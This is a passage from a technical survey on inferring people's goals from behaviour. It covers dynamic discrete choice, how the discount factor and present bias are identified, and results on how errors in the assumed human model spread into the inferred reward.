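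When the arm moved in Ngui and colleagues' simulations, none of the four models they compared could learn that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved instead, a model that calculates the arm's position relative to each object learned roughly the right feature. Two more flexible models marked too large an area as forbidden, and the 2020 method failed to connect the feature with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would find it natural to correct a robot this way. They also specified by hand the object types and properties, such as open, fragile or hot, that the robot could use to build a feature. A preference that depends on some other property, such as who owns the laptop, would still be missing.

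A system that can talk with the person doesn't need a fixed list of candidate goals. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes goals after each round of dialogue, removes those that no longer seem relevant and ranks the rest. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines what people say with what they do, and asks a clarifying question when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. A host could ask the guest about coffee. But a polite guest might say tea is fine even if they want coffee, so the host would need to model how people answer questions as well as how they choose drinks.

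## How economists restrict preferences to measure impatience

When behaviour doesn't fit any candidate goal, an observer can add goals or ask questions. Economists usually have only records of what people chose. They often restrict the possible goals further, because the right restriction lets them measure how much people care about the future.

The economists' counterpart of IRL is dynamic discrete choice, a family of methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. Economists usually use it to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so past data give little idea of what a lower tax would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how economists inferred Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates. They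 predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

### Log-odds and the anchor action

Dynamic discrete choice assumes that a person always takes the best action, but that each action also carries a random reward only she can see. For example, a driver may take the back road one evening because she needs petrol. If these unseen rewards follow a particular distribution (type 1 extreme value), her choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of the causal-entropy planner from the first section. The two fields therefore use the same formula but interpret it differently. A noisily rational model treats the driver's trip as a mistake, while the economists' model treats it as the best choice, made for a reason the observer couldn't see.

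If the unseen rewards are scaled so that β = 1, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their values:

ln [ P(a | s) / P(a′ | s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

Someone who works on 73% of days and stays at home on the rest values working about 1.0 more than staying at home, counting both the day itself and its consequences. But the two values could be 1 and 0, or 6 and 5. Each state gives one fewer difference than there are actions, so economists fix the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero. The survey calls that action the anchor action. If economists also know γ and the transition probabilities, they can calculate all the other rewards exactly.

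The survey calls this step "far from innocuous". Suppose a woman moves to a pleasant town where she enjoys staying at home more than she used to. An observer who sets the reward for staying at home to zero everywhere will conclude that she dislikes working in the town, and will also misjudge how much she liked the move. Together these errors are a case of the potential shaping described in the first section, so they matter only when the transition probabilities change, for example if a housing shortage makes half of all planned moves fall through. Only some predictions about new policies depend on the anchor.

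### Measuring γ with an exclusion restriction

The discount factor γ, which economists often write as β, is harder to infer. Many economists assume a plausible value, such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, object that estimates vary a lot between populations and kinds of choice, and that a wrong γ can badly distort the inferred reward. Choices alone cannot show which γ is right, because once the anchor is fixed at zero, every γ from 0 up to but not including 1 has exactly one set of rewards that fits the behaviour perfectly.

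Suppose a person can either work or stay at home, and staying at home is the anchor. Working gives her a present utility u, which is the economists' word for reward. It also leads to a future payoff of 2 in one situation and 4 in another. The observer records how often she works in each:

- first situation: u + 2γ = 1.0 (she works 73% of the time)
- second situation: u + 4γ = 2.6 (she works 93% of the time)

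If u is the same in both situations, subtracting the first line from the second gives 2γ = 1.6. Then γ = 0.8 and u = −0.6, so she finds work unpleasant and does it for the future payoff. The assumption that u is the same is called an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the difference between the situations from her present utility.

If u may differ between the two situations, any γ fits the data. At γ = 0.6, u is −0.2 in the first situation and 0.2 in the second. At γ = 0, she doesn't care about the future and simply enjoys the work, with u at 1.0 in the first situation and 2.6 in the second.

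By restricting her goals, the observer has therefore measured a property of her planner. The 2019 experiment used known rewards to learn a planner in a similar way, but here the observer only has to know that two rewards are equal, even if their values are unknown. In a related example from the survey, economists assumed that a professional tennis server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions, they could infer what servers believed about where to aim.

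If the restriction is false, the observer measures the planner wrongly. Suppose the true values of u are −0.2 and 0.2. The person's γ is then 0.6, but the observer reports 0.8 and still fits her behaviour perfectly. The error equals the difference in present utility divided by the difference in future payoff, which is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. If the future payoffs had differed by only 0.5, the same difference in utility would have caused an error of 0.8. A good comparison therefore needs situations with very different future payoffs.

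The observer must also know what the person expects to happen. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the worker expects the future payoffs to differ by only 1.7, her γ is 1.6 / 1.7 = 0.94. An observer who assumes she expects a difference of 2 will mistake her pessimism for impatience.

### When more than one γ fits

Economists often credit this method to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. Abbring and Daljord point out that the paper restricts something else, called the current value, which is the difference in value between two plans. The person takes the action in question now under the first plan and the anchor action now under the second. Under both, she takes the anchor action next time and then chooses freely. If the current value is the same in two situations, the equation for γ is as simple as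 the one above and has at most one solution. But it is hard to know whether current values are equal, since they depend on later rewards as well as present ones.

A restriction on present utility is easier to judge, but it doesn't always give a single γ. The worked example took the future payoffs of 2 and 4 as given. In practice, the observer has to work them out from behaviour:

value of a state = value of the anchor action there − ln P(anchor action)

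The less often a person stays at home in some state, the more the state must be worth compared with staying at home in it. The second term is 0.69 if she stays at home half the time and 2.30 if she does so 10% of the time. But the value of staying at home includes everything that happens afterwards, discounted by γ. The difference in future payoffs, D, therefore depends on γ too:

difference in log-odds = γ × D(γ)

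In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the log-odds differ by 0.04, and the discount factor γ could be either 0.34 or 0.95. If γ is 0.34, the two futures differ in value by about 0.12 and the person cares little about them. If γ is 0.95, they differ by only about 0.04 but she cares a lot. A reward ten periods away keeps 60% of its full weight when γ is 0.95, compared with about 0.002% when γ is 0.34.

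Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from special cases, only a finite number of values of the discount factor can fit, and sometimes only one, as long as the observer rules out values arbitrarily close to 1. A 1987 study looked at when Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, replaced their engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so what he did before a replacement no longer matters after it, and this makes D a fixed number. The observer still needs two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run, and Abbring and Daljord doubt that this restriction is plausible.

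They also simulate women who gain experience by working and may lose it by not working. Novices and learners get the same utility from a day's work, but learners are closer to the higher pay of experienced workers and have more to lose. Learners therefore work 56% of the time and novices 44%. Here γ × D(γ) rises steadily with γ, and only the true value of 0.8 fits. An economist who wrongly used Magnac and Thesmar's simpler equation would estimate γ at about 2, as if the women cared twice as much about the next period as about the present.

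A second restriction can rule out false solutions. In another example, one restriction allows γ to be 0.17 or 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 or 0.90, so γ must be 0.90. But when Abbring and Daljord added random errors too small to change the choice probabilities at two decimal places, the two restrictions no longer had a solution in common. Abbring and Daljord could then conclude only that γ lay between 0.10 and 0.28 or between 0.79 and 0.91.

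All these results assume that the observer knows the distribution of the unseen rewards. Abbring and Daljord note that γ could be anything from 0 to 1 if almost any distribution is possible. The observer can therefore use a restriction on goals to measure one part of the planner only if they already know the part that makes choices look random.

### Evidence for an exclusion restriction

A false exclusion restriction can fit the data perfectly, so a good fit does not support the restriction. But data can sometimes refute one. If the log-odds in the work example had been 1.0 and 3.4, a common u would require γ = 1.2, so either the restriction or another assumption would be wrong. Several restrictions that imply the same γ support one another, unless they share a flaw.

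Most of the support has to come from knowledge of the situation. One study used the rules of Medicare Part D, the American insurance program for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who has spent $2,400 pays the same share of her next prescription as one who has spent $2,000, but she is closer to paying full price. If she cuts back before she reaches $2,510, she is probably thinking ahead.

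The price rules are good evidence that the present cost is the same for both patients, but not that the medicine is worth the same to them, because the patient who has spent more may be sicker. Medical records could help check this. An experimenter can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people different future payoffs while keeping their present payoffs the same.

Another restriction, used with shopping data, is that the price of a rival brand of margarine doesn't change the utility of buying this one today. The rival's price does help to predict future prices, which a shopper has reason to care about if she expects to become loyal to whichever brand she buys. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that an earlier study used this restriction and found a discount factor γ of 0.41 per week. If taken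 literally, this estimate means that a reward four weeks away counts for 3% of its value. The estimate can't show whether shoppers are that impatient about margarine or never think about its future price.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that many applications also assume a particular mathematical form for the payoffs. That assumption can determine γ by itself, which makes it hard to tell how much the exclusion restriction contributed. Abbring and Daljord suggest estimating γ from the restriction before working out the utilities.

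### Present bias

A single discount factor γ cannot describe someone who gives special weight to the present. The economist Richard Thaler's example is a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Economists model this with a second parameter, b, between 0 and 1. A reward now has a weight of 1, and a reward t periods later has a weight of b × γᵗ. With b = 0.4 and γ = 0.99 per day, two apples tomorrow are worth 0.79 of an apple today. When both options are at least a year away, b reduces them equally, so the two apples are worth almost twice as much as the one.

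In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used exclusion restrictions to estimate both parameters from women's decisions about mammograms. Their model allowed for people who only partly foresee their own present bias. Abbring and colleagues recount that two of them later argued in a published comment that Fang and Wang's main claim about identifiability had no implications for the model and that the proof was incorrect and incomplete. However, they think the model itself may still be identifiable.

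Their own results cover people who fully foresee their bias. With choices from only two periods, every future reward is one period away and has a weight of b × γ, so the choices reveal only this product. With three or more periods and two suitable exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs of b and γ can fit the choices.

In practice, the two parameters are still hard to separate. Abbring and colleagues simulated the choices of a million people over three periods, with b = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. The exact choice probabilities gave the correct values of both parameters, but estimates from 100 random samples were spread along the curve b × γ = 0.4. A person with b = 0.5 and γ = 0.8 is on the same curve, but she cares more about the distant future and has a stronger present bias. She therefore has more reason to want help sticking to a plan.

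They recommend looking for more direct evidence of present bias, such as reversals like the one with the apples. Another sign is that people choose to limit their future options for no immediate benefit, for example by locking away savings. Even this evidence requires restricting the possible goals, because someone might value apples more on some days than on others.

### What remains ambiguous when the discounting is known

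Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1 / (1 + kt), describes people better than exponential discounting does. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) studied what an observer can learn about the reward function of someone who doesn't discount exponentially. Their earlier work found that, with exponential discounting, the observer could still identify the right policy in the environment where they learned the reward, despite some remaining ambiguity. They prove that with other kinds of discounting, behaviour generally leaves the reward too ambiguous to do this. Most of their results are for tasks that end after a limited number of steps.

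In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Instead of buying the membership or exercising, she can go home, which is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she would like to carry it out. But once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

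The ambiguity arises because different rewards can lead to the same behavior. Suppose the person with these figures is noisily rational with β = 1 and foresees how she will choose later. She buys the membership 39% of the time and, if she has it, exercises 27% of the time. A second person with the same discounting gets no benefit from exercise, dislikes it only slightly (−1) and minds the price less (−0.33), yet she makes the same choices equally often. At the start, the best plan for the first person is to join and exercise, while the best plan for the second is to go home.

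With exponential discounting, two people who valued exercise equally once they had the membership would also have valued it equally at the start. With hyperbolic discounting, they need not have. Using going home as an anchor doesn't help the observer tell the two people apart, because it is worth 0 to both. But if the observer knew that paying for the membership was worth −1, only the first person's rewards would fit.

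## How fast errors in the behaviour model become errors in the reward

The gym example assumed that the observer knew how the person discounts the future and how noisy her choices are. In practice, every planner that researchers write down is at least slightly wrong about people. If a slightly wrong planner always led to a slightly wrong reward function, each improvement to the planner would also improve the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that small errors in the planner usually lead to small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the reward. Both papers offer proofs, and they cover some of the same errors, such as a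 wrong discount factor.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues study an observer who picks the single set of reward parameters θ, such as feature weights, that makes the behaviour most probable, instead of calculating a posterior. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the planner by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones.

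Their first result is negative and applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed planner and any set of observed actions, they construct a true planner that is as close to the assumed one as they like in every state and under every reward, yet leads to badly wrong inferred parameters.

The construction changes the assumed planner only under the true reward function. Under that reward, the person strongly favours a tiny range of actions around each action the observer saw. If the ranges are narrow enough, she almost never acts inside them, so the KL divergence stays small. In one example, an action is a number from 0 to 1, and a higher θ makes higher actions more rewarding. The observer sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the person's θ is below 0.001, and people with such a low θ overvalue a tiny range of actions around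 1 by a factor of a billion.

According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half of its largest possible value. The fraction should be a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a range is off by at most half the range, and squaring a half gives a quarter. The error is still large. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice because the bias has to coincide with the observed actions. A person with this bias would also very rarely produce those observations.

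### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result averages over the data that the person might produce:

E[ ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL(true planner, assumed planner) ]

Here θ̂ is the inferred parameter and θ\* is the true one. The average on the right is over the states the person visits, and it compares the planners only under the true reward.

The bound requires both planners to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. With one parameter, this means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of −c or lower. Once the probability starts to fall as θ increases, it cannot rise again. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

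Suppose the motorway is better for the driver than the back road by θ = 2, and her β is 1. She takes the motorway on 88% of evenings. An observer who assumes β = 0.9 would expect 86% at that θ, and the KL divergence between her actual choice probabilities and this prediction is 0.0022. The observer attributes her extra consistency to a larger θ and infers 2.22. If θ must lie between 0 and 3, c is 0.045 and the error can be at most 0.31. The actual error is 0.22.

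The bound becomes much weaker if the person may be very decisive. If θ could be as high as 10, c would fall to about 0.00005 and the bound would allow an error of nearly 10, the whole range. A driver who almost always takes the motorway behaves much the same at θ = 8 and θ = 10, so a tiny error in the planner can change the estimate of θ by a large amount.

The published proof has a gap when data are limited, because its last step treats behaviour under the true reward as if it came from the inferred one. With unlimited data, a simpler argument gives the same bound. The observer picks the reward under which the assumed planner best predicts the person's behaviour. Under the true reward, the planner's predictions can be worse by at most the KL divergence on the right-hand side of the bound. Log-concavity then limits how far apart two rewards can be if the planner predicts almost equally well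 under both.

Hong and colleagues also give a case where log-concavity fails. On a 3×3 grid, going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It is the best move only if θ is below 4 or above 6, so its probability falls and then rises as θ increases. In the driver's case, a road north might lead both to a concert worth θ and to a quiet lake worth 10 − θ. She is equally likely to turn north at θ = 1 and at θ = 9, so after seeing only that turn, an observer whose model of her behaviour is very slightly wrong could infer either value.

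This can happen whenever an action keeps several plans open, although the person's next few steps often show which plan she had in mind. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the condition mostly unexamined and do not establish whether it typically holds.

### Wrong discount factors and single-number rewards

For a person who discounts at γ\* and an observer who assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the KL divergence:

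KL ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*) ]

|A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. They derive a similar limit for people who are wrong about the transition probabilities. Both limits shrink to zero along with the person's or observer's mistake. However, they limit the squared error in θ, so to halve the guaranteed error, the observer has to reduce the mistake about γ to a quarter.

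The bounds are also very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3, an assumed γ of 0.98 and a true γ of 0.97, the bound on the KL divergence is 500, even though the divergence can't exceed about 150 in that setting.

Their experiments suggest that the errors are usually much smaller. They used three 8×4 gridworlds in which a simulated person tries to reach a goal worth θ, whose true value is 3. On the way she can get trapped in lava, which is worth nothing, or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and 30% of her moves go in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated these slips and others undervalued the future, but the observer assumed neither bias. In all three gridworlds, a small divergence between the planners led to a small error in θ, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

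The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown θ was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls, and the researchers trained one policy to imitate all of them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers built the observer's planner by mixing a near-optimal policy with the imitation policy. The more weight they gave the imitation policy, the more accurately the observer inferred the pad's position. This is encouraging, but the planner improved because the researchers mixed in a policy trained on the players' own behaviour. Someone who corrects one bias and overlooks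 another may not see the same steady improvement, especially if the two biases had partly cancelled each other out.

In every experiment, the unknown reward was a single number. The observer considered 64 values of the goal's reward, from 1 to 4, or 32 positions of the pad. In the gridworlds, the observer knew that the person wanted to reach the goal and that the waypoint was worth exactly 1. Hong and colleagues also assume the data identify θ uniquely, because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. They had therefore severely narrowed the possible goals before introducing any error in the planner.

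### Which errors each planner tolerates

Skalse and Abate start with far fewer restrictions on the goals. The reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state, and the observer knows the person's whole policy. The observer assumes planner f, but the person's true planner is g. They call f ε-robust to this error if it meets four conditions:

1. If f with one reward and g with another produce the same behaviour, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
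2. If f produces the same behaviour from two rewards, those rewards are at most ε apart.
3. For any behaviour that g can produce, some reward makes f produce it too.
4. f and g are different.

The analysis uses a STARC distance to measure how far apart two rewards are. It removes every difference that cannot affect how policies rank in a given environment, such as potential shaping, then scales both rewards to the same length and takes half of the remaining distance. Two rewards that rank all policies in the same order are 0 apart, two that rank them in opposite orders are 1 apart, and unrelated rewards (at right angles as vectors) are about 0.71 apart. A small distance guarantees that a machine loses little by optimising one reward in place of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

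In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also use two all-or-nothing criteria. The first requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the second requires it to rank all policies the same way. The table shows which errors the standard planners tolerate.

| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
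| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is usually ambiguous even without an error |
| Noisily rational | Any true planner that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight α on randomness |

The condition under which noisy rationality preserves the optimal policies is close to Rohin Shah's argument for using noisy rationality as a default. The condition excludes people who systematically choose a worse action more often than the best one, such as someone who keeps stopping at a small nearby reward. It also excludes some causal-entropy planners, since a traveller who often misses connections may usually take the slower direct train.

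### Errors that matter however small they are

The observer can compensate for a wrong β by changing the scale of the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that many other errors cannot be corrected this way. They first consider any small change in the person's behaviour, which could come from a bias or from too few observations. A planner is robust to such changes exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. A planner whose behaviour changes continuously with the reward cannot meet this condition if every reward is possible.

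At β = 1, a driver for whom the motorway is better by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of evenings, and one for whom it is worse by 0.01 takes it on 49.75%. An observer could easily confuse them. The STARC distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum, but their values of θ differ by only 0.02. Sending a driver down the wrong road does her almost no harm if she is nearly indifferent, but it could do her a great deal of harm if she cares a lot and is very careless. An observer cannot tell which is true from her choices, because they depend only on β multiplied by the scale of the reward.

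The result for discount factors doesn't depend on people being nearly indifferent. If the observer's γ differs at all from the person's, Skalse and Abate prove that no ε below 0.5 can be guaranteed. In their example, a route passes through an extra place. Suppose the person's reward also includes +980 for entering that place and −1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At γ = 0.98, these cancel, because the later loss counts as 980. An observer who assumes γ = 0.98 therefore cannot tell whether the true reward includes them. But if the person's γ is 0.97, the loss counts as only 970 and the visit is worth an extra 10. Scaling up both numbers makes the extra value arbitrarily large, however small the difference between the two discount factors.

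Errors in the transition probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose the driver's reward for a clear motorway goes up by 1,000 and her reward for a jam goes down by 4,000. If jams happen on 20% of evenings, the motorway's average reward doesn't change and neither does her behaviour. If they happen on 21%, its average reward falls by 50. Skalse and Abate give another example, in which two rewards both favour moving right on a slippery grid, but one of them favours moving left when the grid isn't slippery.

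These results apply to optimal, noisily rational and causal-entropy planners, and to most other planners that discount exponentially. For people who discount in other ways, the later results in the previous section show that the reward can be ambiguous even if the observer knows exactly how they discount.

### Why both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues' limit shrinks to zero as the observer's γ approaches the person's, while Skalse and Abate find no useful guarantee unless the two are equal. Both results can hold because no candidate set satisfies the assumptions of both. If the set includes every reward, the observer can add potential shaping to any candidate without changing the predicted behaviour. The log-probability of each action then does not change in that direction, so it lacks the downward curvature of at least c that strong log-concavity requires. Strong log-concavity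 therefore rules out the pairs of rewards that Skalse and Abate use in their proof.

A simplified version of the gridworld shows the difference. Suppose a person can choose a reward of 1 after five steps or a reward of 3 after 15 steps. She is noisily rational with a known β, and her discount factor γ is 0.97. The observer assumes γ is 0.98 and knows everything else except the size of the later reward. From how often she chooses it, the observer infers 2.63 instead of 3. If her γ is 0.975, the observer's mistake about γ is half as large and the inferred reward is 2.81, so the error in the reward is also roughly halved. But if the observer also has to infer her rewards for entering and leaving each place on the way, adding 980 for entering one of these places and −1,000 for leaving it fits her behaviour equally well. So does adding any multiple of these two amounts, which means the error in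 the reward has no limit.

The two papers also measure error in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters because an engineer may use the reward in a new environment, and in some environments even a small difference between rewards leads to a large loss. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance, which is defined for one environment and one discount factor. They object that the distance between parameters can be tiny for two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, and very large for two that rank them identically. This objection matters less in Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, where the fixed waypoint sets the scale of the reward.

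Hong and colleagues describe a similar disagreement in Bayesian statistics. A 2015 paper found that two similar models could lead to opposite inferences, while a 2020 paper found that inference was stable under a different measure of similarity.

A candidate set with one unknown number keeps errors in the planner manageable only if everything else about the reward is right. In the simplified gridworld, suppose the observer has the correct γ of 0.98, but the person values the nearer reward at 1.5 instead of the assumed 1. The observer then infers that the later reward is worth 2.39, which is further from the truth than the estimate with the wrong discount factor. However, Skalse and Abate's proofs concern guarantees for every possible reward, so they do not show how often a slightly wrong γ leads to a large error in practice.

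### When restricting the goals restores robustness

An algorithm often has a rule for choosing between rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, such as picking the smallest. Skalse and Abate show that such a rule doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is close to the true one. Suppose two rewards explain the behaviour equally well and are a distance of 1 apart. Either could be the true reward, so an algorithm that picks one of them could be wrong by 1. Even a compromise is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

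Assuming that the true reward is sensible isn't enough either. If the observer has the wrong discount factor γ or the wrong transition probabilities, then for every reward, however sensible, there is a distant one that the observer cannot distinguish from it. The assumption can help with small changes in behaviour, because the proof for that case relies on people who are nearly indifferent.

The negative results can disappear if the observer assumes that the true reward lies in a smaller set and considers only that set. The four conditions then apply within the set. Removing rewards can only make the first two conditions easier to meet, since each forbids certain pairs of rewards. To avoid the problem with discount factors, the set must not contain two rewards that predict the same behaviour at one γ but are far apart at another.

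Economists' anchor action does this. If the anchor's reward is zero in every state, adding potential shaping would make at least one of those rewards nonzero. For any given behaviour, the inferred rewards then change smoothly with the assumed γ. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also removes many of these pairs, because shaping usually adds different amounts to two actions in the same state. The true reward must still satisfy whichever restriction is used.

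A goal prior can play a similar role. Skalse and Abate consider a set that contains the true reward with high probability, such as all rewards below some level of complexity. If the planner is robust within that set and the algorithm chooses a reward from it, the inferred reward is close to the true one with at least that probability. But simplicity alone may not remove the harmful pairs, since a reward of 980 for entering one place and −1,000 for leaving it is easy to describe.

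Scaling every candidate reward to the same length does not stop small changes in behaviour from causing large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can be long because it consists almost entirely of potential shaping, while the part that affects behaviour is close to zero. The observer has to remove the shaping first, then set a minimum length for the remainder. If the driver's preference between the two roads must be at least 1 in either direction, the observer misidentifies the preferred road only when the observed frequency is wrong by at least 23 percentage points. With more than two options, the observer also needs a maximum length, because people who almost always take their favourite reveal very little about how they rank the rest.

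Restricting the goals can also remove robustness. Skalse and Abate state that if a planner tolerates an error when every reward is possible, it also tolerates that error in any smaller set of rewards where the two planners still differ. Their proof assumes that the third condition still holds, meaning that the smaller set contains a reward that reproduces the person's behaviour under the assumed planner. The set may not contain one, and the observer then has to use the closest fit.

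In the drinks example, suppose the guest likes only tea and has a β of 0.5. The guest then takes tea on 45% of visits and coffee and juice on 27% each. The host assumes β = 3 and considers four goals, "tea only", "coffee only", "juice only" and "tea and coffee equally", with every liked drink worth 1. "Tea only" is true, but at β = 3 it makes so many coffees very unlikely. Over many visits, the odds in favour of "tea and coffee equally" over "tea only" grow by about 22% per visit, so the host eventually becomes certain of the wrong goal.

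If the host also considered that tea might be worth only a sixth as much, that candidate would fit the behaviour exactly and the host would rank the drinks correctly. This explains how a wrong β can be harmless in Skalse and Abate's theorem but harmful in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, where every candidate had the same length. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, and the same is true here. A host who assumed β = 0.5 for a guest whose β was 3 would still settle on "tea only".
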